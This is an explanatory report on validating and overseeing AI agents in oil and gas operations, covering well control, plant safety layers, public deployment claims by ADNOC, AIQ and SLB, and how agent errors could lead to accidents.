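# Agentic AI in oil and gas operations: validation, human oversight and failure modes

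## How wells and plants are run, and what an AI agent adds

Oil and gas companies find hydrocarbons in underground rock, drill wells to reach them, and run plants that separate and treat what the wells produce. They have used software in this work for decades, from simulators that forecast a field's output to controllers that keep the pressure in a vessel steady. Companies and their suppliers are now adding AI agents, which are programs built around an AI model that choose and carry out a sequence of steps, using tools such as databases, simulators or control interfaces. Many newer agents use a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to interpret requests and write replies.

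The part of the operation an agent works on mostly determines how much harm a wrong step can do and how long people have to catch it. Planning a field takes months, while a driller facing an unwanted flow into the well may have minutes to respond.

### From reservoir model to producing well

Reservoir engineers start with a model of the porous rock that holds the oil and gas. They divide the rock into a grid of cells and give each cell a porosity (how much fluid it can hold), a permeability (how easily fluid moves through it) and a starting content of oil, water and gas. A reservoir simulator then moves forward in time steps. At each step, the flow into each cell minus the flow out of it, including into any well, must equal the change in what the cell holds. Flow between neighbouring cells depends on the pressure difference, the permeability and how viscous the fluid is. The simulator calculates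 pressures across the field and each well's rates of oil, water and gas over years or decades.

The input deck is the set of files that describe the rock, fluids, wells and schedule to the simulator. In history matching, engineers adjust the model until its calculated production resembles the wells' actual production. They then use the model to compare plans. A good match does not prove the model right, because quite different arrangements of rock can give the same production history.

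Many people are involved in decisions at this stage. In Norway, the companies that hold a licence narrow many options to one concept, then make an investment decision and send the authorities a development plan, according to the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Developments on the NCS*. Aker BP submitted its plan for the Hod field in June 2020 and received approval that December, according to *Norway Approves Aker BP's Hod Field Development Plan* (Tomic, 2020). Many reviewers therefore have a chance to catch an error in a reservoir model, but if they miss it, a well can end up in the wrong place.

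Drilling is faster and leaves less room for error. The crew pumps drilling mud, a dense fluid, down the drill pipe and out through the bit. The mud carries rock cuttings back up the annulus, the gap between the pipe and the wall of the hole, and its weight holds back the fluids in the rock. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) explains two limits on the mud's pressure. If it falls below the pore pressure, which is the pressure of the fluids in the rock, those fluids enter the well. This is called a kick, and it can become a blowout. If the mud's pressure rises above the fracture pressure, at which the rock cracks, mud drains into the rock, and severe losses can lower the pressure in the well enough to cause a kick as well.

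The space between the limits is the pressure window. An illustration with invented numbers shows how narrow it can be. In oilfield units, a column of still mud exerts

pressure (psi) = 0.052 × mud density (pounds per gallon) × vertical depth (feet).

At 10,000 feet, each extra pound per gallon of mud weight adds 520 psi. If the pore pressure there is 6,000 psi and the fracture pressure is 6,600 psi, the mud must weigh between about 11.5 and 12.7 pounds per gallon. If friction from pumping adds another 200 psi at the bottom of the hole, the upper limit falls to about 12.3. In real wells, the mud must also suit weaker rock higher up. GEO ExPro's *Geomechanical models not a luxury but a risk management tool* puts the lower limit at the pore pressure or the pressure at which the hole starts to collapse, whichever is higher. When no single mud weight suits the whole open hole, the crew lines the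 upper part with steel casing, cements it in place and drills on.

The blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on top of the well, is the backup to the mud. The Chief Counsel's report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling describes its parts, which include an annular preventer, a rubber ring that squeezes shut around the pipe; pipe rams, steel blocks that close around it; and blind shear rams, which cut the pipe and seal the hole. In a routine kick, the driller closes the annular preventer or the pipe rams and pumps in heavier mud. The rams take between 40 seconds and a minute to close. Some can also close automatically, for instance when the stack loses its power, communication and hydraulic lines to the rig, but in ordinary operations the driller decides whether to close them.

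That decision depends on noticing the kick. Drillers look for more fluid coming out than going in, a rising level in the mud tanks, or flow while the pumps are off. These signals are coarse, according to Fraser, Lindley and colleagues (2014) in *Early Kick Detection Methods and Technologies*. In a tank with a surface of 400 square feet, a one-inch rise means about six barrels, and they estimate that the smallest gain drillers can reliably detect is about ten. Fluid can also take two minutes or more to travel from the well to the tank. With a four-minute delay, a kick of ten barrels a minute brings in 40 barrels before the tank sensors register it.

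The Deepwater Horizon rig, which was finishing BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, shows how quickly a crew can lose control of a well. At about 9:30 p.m. on April 20, 2010, the crew stopped the pumps to investigate an odd pressure reading. A crew member activated the annular preventer at 9:41, mud was spilling onto the rig floor by 9:43, and the first explosion came at 9:49. Eleven people died. The National Commission's investigators found warning signs in the data from 9:01 onward and concluded that the crew had plenty of time to close the well if anyone had considered a kick. The driller had to set the display alarms by hand, and anyone tracking volumes during that operation had to do the subtraction themselves. This manual work helps explain why companies want software to help monitor wells. JPT, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' journal, describes a project in which an operator,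 a rig contractor and an equipment supplier set out to automate the first response to a kick, starting with better detection.

Once a well is complete, an assembly of valves called a production tree replaces the blowout preventer. From then on, engineers and control-room operators decide how far to open each well, how much gas or water to inject and when to shut something down for repair. Wartmann and Ydstie write in *Distributed Optimization and Control of Offshore Oil Production* that this routine optimisation happens hourly or daily, while decisions about how to drain the reservoir span the life of the field.

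### The layers of a plant

Production flows into a plant, which has its own defences. In a separator, for example, gas rises off the oil inside a pressure vessel. The set points here are invented for illustration. The basic control system reads the pressure from instruments and moves the gas outlet valve to hold it at 50 bar. At 60 bar an alarm sounds, and an operator has to find the cause and act. At 70 bar the safety instrumented system closes the inlet, using its own sensor, logic and valve, which engineers keep separate from normal control. At 80 bar a spring-loaded relief valve opens, with no software involved.

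*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator HSE, calls the automatic shutdown a trip and distinguishes it from an interlock, which blocks an action that could start a hazard. HSE typically assumes that even in a well-designed system, an operator fails to take the correct action one in every ten times it is needed. The protective layers that act if the operator fails are therefore very important, and HSE wants them to be independent of the control system and of each other. If the controller and the shutdown system read the same faulty pressure sensor, one fault disables both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

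People can also defeat the protection layers. *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional*, a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes a plant that had a pressure controller, a high-pressure interlock and relief valves. On the day of the accident, the controller was in manual mode, the interlock was bypassed, and the relief valves were out of service because they had leaked before. Staff had routinely switched off safeguards to keep production moving, and the accident caused tens of millions of dollars in damage.

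All of this equipment, apart from purely mechanical devices, is part of operational technology (OT), which comprises the computers, networks and controllers that monitor and run physical equipment. Engineers often map OT with the Purdue model, which numbers the networks from the plant floor upward. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, puts sensors and valves at level 0, local controllers at level 1, and supervisory systems and operator screens at level 2. Level 3 holds site-wide systems such as the historian, a database of past plant measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the office and business networks. According to CISA, predictive machine-learning models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

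Keeping an AI system on the office network, at level 4, gives some protection, but less than it appears to, because people act on the system's advice. The system may be unable to open a valve itself, but an operator may open it on the system's recommendation. In *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a review that the certification company DNV prepared for Norway's offshore regulator, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) observe that companies increasingly base decisions on software once considered merely advisory. They therefore count advisory, planning and condition-monitoring systems as "safety-related", alongside control and shutdown systems, even though few established standards cover advisory and planning systems.

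### What a language-model agent consists of

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, with no access to yesterday's drilling report or the pressure in a separator. Developers turn it into an agent by adding standing instructions, retrieval, tools and a loop. The instructions set out the job, the available tools and the form of the answer. Retrieval searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. *From Detection to Action* (2026) explains that this helps with outdated training knowledge and with hallucination, the production of fluent but false statements. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a database query or a simulator run. The loop feeds each result back to the model, which then calls another tool or writes its answer.

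In *TADI*, Lu (2026) built a system of this kind on Equinor's public records of Volve, a North Sea field. It has a database of 65,447 rows for structured queries, a second store of 36,709 documents that it searches by meaning, and twelve tools made for drilling questions. In an invented example, an engineer asks why one section of a well took longer than planned. The model might first request the hours spent on each activity, find a long gap on two dates, and then search the daily reports for those dates. It finds a note about stuck pipe and writes an answer citing both records. If the first query had named the wrong well, the answer would describe that well instead, even though every number in it came from a real record.

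In this arrangement, the model only produces a query request, and ordinary software carries it out or refuses it. A company can enforce limits in that software. Lu suggests that the design of the tools affects the quality of the analysis more than the size of the model does. This is a reasonable starting point for design, but the evidence is a set of case studies and a qualitative comparison with parts of the system removed, which don't measure the effect.

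Larger systems split the work among specialised agents. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a copilot (an assistant built into a company's working software) for onshore fields where engineers deal with roughly 20,000 free-text reports a year. A central model passes each question to a sub-agent. One queries databases, another reads engineering drawings, and another uses physics-based calculations to size tubing and gas-lift equipment. Fixed checks limit what the sub-agents can conclude.

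Some products sold as "AI agents" are built differently. CISA defines the term broadly enough to include language-model systems and other combinations of machine learning that can act autonomously, and vendors use it at least as broadly. It can refer to four quite different kinds of system.

| Kind of system | How it arrives at an output | What a test has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-logic automation | Engineers write the rule in advance | The rule does what the specification requires, and the specification covers the hazard |
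| Trained anomaly detector | A model compares new sensor data with patterns learned from old data | How many real events it misses and how many false alarms it raises, on wells it has not seen |
| Reinforcement-learning controller | A policy learned by trial and reward, usually in a simulator, turns measurements into settings | How it behaves near limits, with bad sensors, and where the simulator differs from the plant |
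| Language-model agent | A model picks steps and tools from instructions, a request and earlier results | Whether it finds the right records, uses tools correctly and stays within its permissions, over repeated runs |

Fixed logic is the easiest to inspect because someone can read the rule, but Markussen and colleagues note that there are usually too many possible combinations of inputs to test them all. Language-model agents are harder to test because developers usually build some randomness into the model's output. The same question can produce different steps on different runs, so one successful run is weak evidence that the agent is reliable.

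A reinforcement-learning controller has a much narrower job. In *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal well control in subsurface systems* (2022), the controller sets the pressures at the bottom of production and injection wells. It chooses one setting per well at each control step to maximise an economic measure over the whole period, as new production data arrive between steps. It does not work with text, so it cannot misread or invent a document. The danger is that the training simulator left out something that matters in the real field.

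Some products also combine a trained classifier with a language model. In *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (2026), the classifier detects the fault, and the language model justifies, checks and names the result. Buyers need separate tests for the detection and the language model's output, since a persuasive explanation can accompany a wrong detection.

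### Three levels of authority

An AI system's capabilities are separate from the authority a company gives it. In advisory use, the system only recommends actions. In supervised use, it acts with human approval. In closed-loop use, it acts on equipment by itself within set limits. A drilling assistant moves from advisory to closed-loop use, with no change to its model, once someone connects it to the rig's controls and removes the approval step.

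The onshore copilot in *Separating Capability from Permission* only gives advice. Its operating principle ends with the words "human decides", and an engineer who distrusts a tubing calculation can ignore it. The copilot still poses an indirect risk, because a driller or operator who follows bad advice may get no alarm until the process is already unsafe.

Markussen and colleagues' example of supervised use is automated drilling, in which AI adjusts drilling parameters in real time while operators oversee it. They describe a class of application rather than a particular rig, and oversight within that class can take very different forms. A driller who approves each change has a chance to stop a bad one beforehand, while one who only watches has to notice it first. By their account, people in such systems step in only for strategic decisions and when something goes wrong, which is already close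 to closed-loop use.

Yokogawa (2025) announced that several reinforcement-learning "AI agents" run in closed loop at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, directly controlling the unit that strips acid gas from the feed. The company trained them in a simulator of the plant, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied. Yokogawa reported reductions of 10 to 15 percent in the use of amine (the absorbing chemical) and steam, and about 5 percent in power. These are the vendor's own initial results, from before a detailed evaluation was complete, and the announcement has no figures for errors or for how often operators had to take over.

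In the research literature, "closed-loop reservoir management" means that engineers feed new production data back into the reservoir model and optimise the well settings again. The term can mislead because "loop" refers to the flow of information, and a person may still approve every setting.

In *AI on the fast track*, its summary of the DNV review, Norway's offshore regulator Havtil expects AI to be used first in advisory roles and, in the longer term, in control functions, including well control. Safety functions come last because the standards for their software place a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to use AI in them.

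## Finding out what has been deployed and what it may do

Havtil expects AI to arrive first in advisory roles, but companies seldom state in public which role a new system has. They announce that they have deployed an agent, and "deployed" can mean anything from a signed contract to software running at every well. Anyone approving such a system, or checking an earlier approval, needs to know what the system can change, who approves its actions and how many assets it runs on. If the company claims a benefit, they also need to know what the company measured, what baseline it used and whether anyone else checked the result.

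What a system can change depends on its connections, whatever its maker calls it. A list of its tools and permissions would show this, but press releases rarely include one, so outsiders usually have to infer how much authority it has from the tasks described. It is even harder to determine how people approve its actions, because "human oversight" can mean that a person signs off on each action beforehand or that someone reads a log the next day.

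Many published figures measure use instead of accuracy. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, rolled out Microsoft's Copilot assistant across the business in November 2023. Computer Weekly reported that more than 40,000 employees had since completed AI training, with utilisation above 90 percent and productivity gains of more than 70,000 hours a month. Spread over 40,000 people, that is about 1.75 hours each per month. The figures suggest that people use the tool and that it saves some time. They don't measure how often it is wrong, and an unnoticed wrong answer could count as time saved.

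An approver would learn more from three other items. An error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong, or of real events that the system misses. A test protocol is the written plan for a test, covering the data, scoring and pass mark. An override rate is the share of recommendations or actions that people reject or reverse. A rate near zero could mean that the advice is excellent or that people have stopped checking it.

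### An operations centre for more than 120 rigs

Public figures for one ADNOC drilling system are unusually specific. MarineLink's *ADNOC, SLB Deploy AI Platform to Manage Drilling Operations* (2026) reported in August that ADNOC and the oilfield services company SLB (formerly Schlumberger) had deployed a "Real-Time Operations Center" platform across more than 120 rigs. The platform collects live data from the rigs in one place, shows it on automated dashboards and flags possible problems. It is built on SLB's DrillOps software and runs in ADNOC's own cloud.

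As MarineLink describes it, the platform is advisory. It helps engineers at ADNOC Onshore and ADNOC Offshore make decisions, and MarineLink does not mention it sending commands to a rig. But MarineLink does mention a transition toward "more autonomous" operations, so approval of today's version should not carry over to a later one with wider permissions.

According to MarineLink, the platform cuts engineering effort by 30 to 40 percent and lets engineers support two to three times as many rigs "while maintaining effective oversight". If the work per rig falls by 30 percent, an engineer can cover about 1.4 times as many rigs (1 ÷ 0.7), and a 40 percent cut raises that to about 1.7. Covering two to three times as many would require a cut of 50 to 67 percent.

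Both claims could still be true. They may refer to different tasks or different teams, or the engineers may now spend less time looking at each rig. The last possibility matters most to an approver, because giving each engineer more rigs can weaken supervision, and "effective oversight" is the only part of the claim without a number.

MarineLink also reported that the platform helps cut incident response times by 4 to 12 hours. Those responses must previously have taken more than four hours, so the incidents can't be kicks, which a crew must deal with in minutes. At Macondo, the first explosion came 48 minutes after the first warning signs in the data. The saving more plausibly applies to slower problems, such as equipment wear, and a buyer should not read it as evidence about well control.

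The claim of avoiding "up to one to two days of rig downtime" lacks a time period and a number of rigs. If it means one to two days per rig per year, a fleet of 120 rigs avoids 120 to 240 rig-days of downtime annually. If it describes the best single incident so far, the total could be a day or two.

The report gives no baseline period or test method for any of these figures, and no rate of missed problems or false alarms. ADNOC and SLB may well have all of this information.

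SLB's product names can also be confusing. Lumi, launched in 2024, is a platform that connects a customer's data and hosts AI models. Tela, launched in late 2025, is an agentic assistant that SLB offers within its software for work such as interpreting well logs and anticipating drilling problems. If a company says it uses Lumi, the public learns where its data and models sit, but not what any agent may do with them. What Tela may do also depends on the installation. One customer might let it only summarise logs, while another might connect it to software that changes a drilling plan. MarineLink credits the ADNOC centre to DrillOps and doesn't mention Lumi or Tela, so the centre's figures are not evidence for either product. SLB has publicly described what Tela can do, but there is no well-known public error rate or override rate for it.

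### ENERGYai

ENERGYai is the best-known agent programme in the industry, and ADNOC and its supplier, AIQ, have made statements about it at every stage since 2024. Semafor describes AIQ as a joint venture between ADNOC and Presight, a unit of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42. Warner (2026), in *AI firm AIQ pilots new tools for oil patch*, points out that ADNOC is AIQ's largest customer as well as a shareholder. When AIQ reports a success at ADNOC, the customer, the supplier and the supplier's owner all have an interest in the result.

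At the launch in November 2024, the companies described their plans for the system. The press release, carried by Zawya, said that AIQ was developing the system with G42 and Microsoft and that it "will integrate" OpenAI's models. DigitalRefining's version listed agents for seismic analysis, energy efficiency and real-time process monitoring. The companies expected the system to shorten the preparation of field development plans from one or two years to weeks.

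A 90-day trial followed. JPT's *ADNOC and AIQ Successfully Complete Trial Phase of Agentic AI* reported that it used a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and data from more than 15 percent of ADNOC's onshore and offshore wells. A model of this size can still give wrong answers about a reservoir. The 15 percent refers to the wells that supplied data, and the number of wells where anyone used the agents' output may differ.

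Oil Review Middle East's *ADNOC, AIQ launch proof-of-concept trial of ENERGYai* reports that the ENERGYai trial showed significant improvements in speed and accuracy. AIQ later quantified these improvements in Energy Connects' *How intelligence and AI impact the value chain*, citing seismic interpretation up to ten times faster and 70 percent higher accuracy in subsurface modelling.

Seismic interpretation means working out the shape of buried rock layers from the sound waves they reflect. The speed claim would be fairly easy to check by timing the old and new methods on the same surveys. "Up to" gives only the best case, and the typical gain may be much smaller. Accuracy is harder to check because nobody can see the rock except where a well passes through it.

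"70 percent higher accuracy" could also mean several things. To use invented numbers, the share of layer boundaries the system places correctly might have risen from 50 to 85 percent, or its average error in a layer's depth might have fallen from 10 metres to 3. The meaning also depends on what AIQ scored the system against. A test on wells the system had never seen would give some indication of how well it identifies the actual rock layers, while a comparison with the work of ADNOC's own geologists would measure agreement with them, including any mistakes they made.

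In March 2025 AIQ announced a three-year, $340 million contract to deploy agentic AI for ADNOC. According to JPT's *AIQ Announces $340 Million Contract From ADNOC for Deployment of Agentic AI*, the first operational version was due in mid-2025 and would have five agents for subsurface tasks. ADNOC would test it at several assets before extending it to thousands more wells. By the end of the contract, AIQ would complete the rollout to all of ADNOC's upstream assets, which include more than 28 producing fields.

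The contract covers ENERGYai "and a suite of related AI solutions", so the price of the agents alone is unknown. The total also needs to be traced to its original source, because Oil Review Middle East's *AIQ wins US$360mn ADNOC contract for agentic AI deployment* gives $360 million in the headline and $340 million in the text. The large order shows that ADNOC was satisfied enough with the trial to pay for more, but it is weaker evidence of quality because ADNOC owns part of AIQ.

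An approver would also want to know which model the trial tested. JPT lists OpenAI models among the contracted system's components, but EconoTimes' *ADNOC Signs OpenAI Frontier Deal With G42, Gulf News Reports* (2026) notes that the contract announcement did not name them. If the model now in use differs from the 70-billion-parameter model in the trial, the trial's accuracy figures are for a system ADNOC no longer runs.

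### What was running by late 2026

ADNOC has put ENERGYai into use, but it is unclear how widely. ADNOC's review of 2025 says that it began deploying the system across its value chain that year and that the system was cutting time in "some of our most essential business processes". *Arabisk olieselskab indgår aftale med OpenAI*, published by the Danish newspaper B.T. in November 2026, still described ENERGYai as ADNOC's own AI solution. Neither source gives the number of agents, wells or fields involved, and there is no public confirmation that the five subsurface agents arrived on schedule. The contract runs into 2028, so the full rollout was not yet due. AIQ's chief executive, Dennis Jol, told The National (2025) that the companies had not discussed an extension.

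Larger published counts cover AI use cases, which may not involve agents. A use case might be a model that predicts when a pump will fail. ADNOC's chief executive, Sultan Al Jaber, said in November 2025 that the company had introduced more than 200 AI use cases, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi's Adnoc Uses AI to Reduce Unplanned Shutdowns by Half* (2025). Semafor reported that Jol put the number AIQ had developed at ADNOC at nearly 300. One supplier's systems can also have very different levels of authority. RoboWell, a separate AIQ product, adjusts producing wells in a closed loop.

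Al Jaber also said that these uses were helping to cut unplanned shutdowns by half. The meaning of that figure depends heavily on the comparison period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant had twelve unplanned shutdowns in one year and six in the next, after it installed AI monitoring. The AI might have prevented six shutdowns, but the plant might also have replaced its worst compressor, or the first year might have had an unusually high number by chance. Figures from similar plants without the software over the same two years would help separate these explanations.

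AIQ has moved on to a newer product, Genesis, which it calls an operating system for energy companies. Warner reports that Genesis runs agents across upstream and downstream operations without depending on any single model provider. Jol told her that the Iran war had turned AIQ's technology from a nice-to-have into a source of crucial real-time insight into drilling, production and facilities. Warner's headline refers to pilots, while Sky News Arabia (2026) reported AIQ's statement that Genesis was already in live operation with some customers. Both could be true if they describe different sites. A buyer told that Genesis is "live" should ask which parts are live and where, and should not assume that results from ENERGYai's trial apply to Genesis.

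Being able to swap models protects the customer if a provider raises its prices or withdraws a model, but it also makes the system harder to approve, because each swap changes the part that interprets requests and chooses steps. An approval should therefore name the model version and state what ADNOC or any other operator must test again after a change.

### The agreement with OpenAI and G42

On 2 November 2026, ADNOC signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI and G42 to use OpenAI Frontier, a platform launched in February for building and managing AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*). The models will run on G42's computing infrastructure in the United Arab Emirates. ADNOC called itself the first energy company to deploy Frontier, but the partners did not disclose the deal's value or a rollout date. The announcement shows that ADNOC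 has committed to using the platform, but there is no operating record yet.

The first application is field master planning, the long-range plan for developing an entire field. According to EconoTimes, summarising a report by Gulf News, the inputs are decades of company records covering stacked reservoirs, thousands of wells and hundreds of surface facilities. The system would assess geology, infrastructure and project economics together. A second application would estimate the value of crude oil still underground, with agents continuously forecasting supply, demand, prices and margins. According to B.T., ADNOC also wants connected AI tools to assess how operational decisions affect production, refining, logistics and sales.

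None of this requires control of equipment. The likely harm is a bad plan, such as a design for a plant of the wrong size or a production schedule that suits a price forecast better than it suits the reservoir. Reviewers can catch such errors if the company leaves time for review.

ADNOC expects Frontier to prepare complex development plans in hours instead of months. When ENERGYai launched two years earlier, it was promised to cut the work from one or two years to weeks. ENERGYai may have already shortened the work, or the two claims may cover different stages of it, since a first draft takes less time than a plan that every department has checked. If specialists still need several weeks to examine the draft, the total time falls much less than the headline figure suggests. Dropping those weeks of review would save more time, but partly by removing checks that were built into the slower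 process.

ADNOC said the platform will support its experts, "who will retain oversight of consequential decisions". webindia123's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42* (2026) quotes those words and introduces them with a stronger paraphrase, that "operational authority remains anchored with its personnel". Stanciuc wrote that human experts will remain responsible for overseeing major decisions, and EconoTimes attributed a similar line to Gulf News. These reports should count as one piece of evidence because they all cover the same ADNOC announcement.

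The commitment is welcome, but it leaves the important terms undefined. "Oversight" need not mean approval in advance. ADNOC has not published a test for which decisions are "consequential", and in planning they are hard to identify. An agent might make hundreds of small choices before a plan reaches a reviewer, such as which old well tests to trust or how to fill a gap in the data. Each looks minor, yet one wrong assumption about whether two reservoirs are connected could change where the wells go. A committee that approves the final investment could fully oversee that decision without ever seeing the assumption.

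A usable version of the commitment would name the person who approves each type of decision and specify what needs approval, such as any change to a well location or any spending above a fixed sum. It would also require the system to record its assumptions where the approver can see them.

### Other operators

Public statements from other companies have similar gaps. Equinor, Norway's state-controlled oil company, said in January 2026 that AI had saved it $130 million in 2025, through uses such as monitoring rotating machinery, planning wells and interpreting seismic data. The total combines different kinds of software, so readers can't tell what an agent contributed. It also depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the AI, which can vary with who makes it. For example, if a model warns of a bearing failure and engineers replace the bearing, the saving could be counted as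 the price of an emergency repair or as the value of a week's lost production that might never have occurred.

By contrast, Yokogawa stated plainly how much authority the agents have at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. The early savings figures do not establish how reliable the agents are.

The table sets the main deployments side by side. "Unknown" means that the public statements do not settle the point.

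| System | Task | Level of authority | Scale | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENERGYai, ADNOC and AIQ | Seismic analysis, geological modelling, process monitoring | Unknown; the tasks suggest mainly advisory use | In use since 2025; number of agents and fields unknown | AIQ's claims of speed and accuracy from a 90-day trial; no public error rate, test protocol or override rate |
| OpenAI Frontier at ADNOC | Field planning, then valuing crude before production | Experts oversee "consequential decisions"; approval steps unknown | Agreement signed November 2026; rollout date unknown | Expected time savings only |
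| Real-Time Operations Center, ADNOC and SLB | Monitoring rigs and flagging problems | Advisory, as MarineLink describes it | More than 120 rigs | Figures for effort, response time and downtime; no baseline, error rate or override rate in the report |
| Tela, SLB | Assistant for subsurface, drilling and production work | Depends on the installation | Unknown | Product descriptions; no well-known public error or override rate |
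| Reinforcement-learning agents, Aramco's Fadhili plant | Controlling acid gas removal | Closed loop | Several agents at one plant | Yokogawa's initial energy and chemical savings; no error or takeover rate in the announcement |
| Equinor's AI programme | Machine monitoring, well planning, seismic interpretation | Varies by use | Several parts of the company | Company estimate of money saved |

Operators may have run tests even where the last column has a gap, since they have commercial reasons to keep results private. A trial that led to a $340 million contract presumably had some criteria for success. Someone inside the company can ask for the list of permissions, the model version, the test protocol with its failures, and the log of overrides. They should also ask for separate counts of the assets where people act on the output and those in shadow mode, where the system runs on live data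 but nobody acts on its output. If the supplier can't produce these records for the person responsible for approval, that is a much more serious sign than their absence from a press release.

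## Tracing how an agent's error could lead to an accident

Once an approver knows what an agent is allowed to do, the next step is to work out how its mistakes could affect a well or a plant. The error rate alone isn't enough to judge this, because an agent that gets 2 percent of its answers wrong may be good enough for summarising old reports but far too unreliable for recommending a mud weight.

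The approver can take a single wrong output, assume nobody has noticed it, and trace its effects until something stops them or someone gets hurt. At this stage, the approver doesn't need to know why the model made the error. The trace should record the output, the person or device that uses it, the barrier it affects, the time left to notice the error and the worst credible outcome. A barrier is a technical, operational or organisational measure that prevents an accident or limits its harm, such as a relief valve or a rule that a second engineer checks every casing design.

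Finding every person and program that uses the agent's output usually takes the most work. In Havtil's *AI requires a holistic perspective*, Torleif Husebø, the regulator's head of process integrity, distinguishes systems that affect safety indirectly, often decision support, from those that affect it directly, such as emergency shutdown. He sees "only a small step" between software that optimises drilling and software with a safety-critical impact. Often that step is one more person or program using a number produced for another purpose.

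### A slow path: the wrong reservoir forecast

Suppose an agent prepares the input deck for a simulation to help place a new well. It copies the schedule from an old deck in which a nearby water injector is closed, although the injector has been running for four years. The simulator accepts the deck and produces a forecast in which the reservoir pressure is too low and the injected water is too far away.

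Reservoir engineers use the forecast to choose the well's location. The barrier is their technical review, followed by reviews by managers and licence partners. The reviewers have months to find the mistake. History matching might expose it, because the model would fail to reproduce the pressures in existing wells. But an engineer or an agent could also improve the match by changing the permeability, which would hide the missing injector and make the model's description of the rock wrong. The operator would then probably drill an expensive well that produces mostly water.

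The error is more dangerous if the drilling team takes its expected pressure from the same model, because the team then chooses mud that is too light. The crew then has only minutes to save themselves from an error that people had months to find.

A similar accident happened at Chevron's Frade field off Brazil in November 2011, though no AI agent was reported to be involved. Brazil's oil regulator, ANP, describes the sequence in *Relatório anual segurança operacional*, its safety report for that year. Chevron's own water injection had raised the pressure in part of the reservoir. When a new well reached that part, the drilling mud could not hold the fluids back and the well kicked. The crew closed the blowout preventer, which raised the pressure on the walls of the hole. The rock cracked in a weak section just below the last casing, and oil escaped through the fractures to the seabed.

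About 3,700 barrels spilled, according to Offshore Energy's *ANP Concludes Frade Field Accident Investigation (Brazil)*. ANP concluded that Chevron had misjudged the reservoir pressure despite having 62 wells in the field to learn from. It also found that the company had dismissed rock-strength tests from three earlier wells that indicated the design needed to change. According to the Brazilian news site IHU, a Chevron executive said soon after the leak that the company had underestimated the pressure and set the mud weight for a different pressure. Chevron still rejected the regulator's criticism and said it had acted diligently (Valle and Torres, 2012).

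Frade also shows why an approver should check what each barrier depends on. A wrong picture of the underground can weaken the mud and the blowout preventer at once, even though they look like separate defences. Closing the preventer helps only if the rock below the casing can take the pressure.

### A fast path: the wrong pressure estimate

Suppose an agent makes a smaller error during drilling at the invented well from earlier, where the pore pressure is 6,000 psi and the fracture pressure is 6,600 psi at 10,000 feet. The agent reads the drilling data, estimates the pore pressure at 5,700 psi and recommends mud of 11.2 pounds per gallon. That mud exerts 5,824 psi (0.052 × 11.2 × 10,000), which seems to leave a margin of 124 psi but is actually 176 psi below the true pore pressure.

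The crew may not notice the error immediately. While the pumps run, friction adds about 200 psi at the bottom of the hole, which brings the total to 6,024 psi, just enough to hold the fluids back. The well behaves normally, and several hours of steady drilling would look like good evidence for the agent's estimate. When the crew stops the pumps to add a length of pipe, the added pressure disappears and the well starts to flow.

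The agent could also overestimate the pore pressure and recommend a mud weight of 12.6 pounds per gallon. The rock can withstand that while the pumps are off, but turning them on lowers the upper limit to about 12.3, so the rock cracks.

In advisory use, a drilling engineer or driller can compare the estimate with other signs before acting on it, while in closed-loop use the rig's equipment acts on it. Either way, the error weakens the mud, which is the first barrier against a kick. The crew must then rely on kick detection and the blowout preventer, and the worst outcome is a fatal blowout.

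An approver can work out the time left to notice a problem by subtracting the delays from the time until serious harm. In a hypothetical well, gas would pass the blowout preventer 12 minutes after the flow begins, the extra fluid takes four minutes to show in the tanks, and the rams take one minute to close. The crew then has seven minutes to notice the gain, interpret it and decide what to do. They may have less time if the agent's estimate also sets the level at which the kick alarm sounds.

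### Six failure modes

Wrong outputs are hardest to catch by reading when they are plausible. Anyone will reject a rock porosity of 220 percent, but if an agent gives 22 percent instead of 12, the value looks fine. A physics check, which tests whether a result obeys physical laws, passes both 12 and 22 percent. Markussen and colleagues point out that software may also raise no alarm in a situation outside its training. People have trouble spotting small deviations from normal operation, and these can be dangerous where the margins are narrow.

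Stale or mislabelled data can mislead an agent that reasons correctly. A pressure measured accurately before water injection began may be useless now. Depths are also easy to confuse, because drillers record both the length of the hole and its vertical depth, and the mud's pressure must be calculated from the vertical depth. In a slanted well that is 10,000 feet long but 8,500 feet deep, using the length overstates the pressure of 12-pound-per-gallon mud by 936 psi (0.052 × 12 × 1,500).

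An agent can also correctly solve a different problem from the one it was given. An engineer might ask for well settings that maximise oil recovery over 20 years while keeping the pressure below a limit, and receive settings that maximise it over five years, or without the limit. This can happen even when the simulation is flawless. A fidelity check, which tests whether the result answers the original request, would catch the error.

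An agent and an existing barrier against its mistakes can fail together if they share a sensor, a computer or a data feed, which is known as a common-cause failure. Manual override is a common example. Markussen and colleagues note that it is not an independent barrier if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI. Having a person in the loop doesn't guarantee independence either, because bad data can mislead the operator along with the agent.

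Systems from different suppliers can work against each other. One might recommend pumping faster to clear rock cuttings out of the hole while another recommends pumping slower to protect weak rock. Each recommendation could be correct for its system's goal, and the driller has to choose between them. In closed-loop control, each controller may keep correcting the other's changes.

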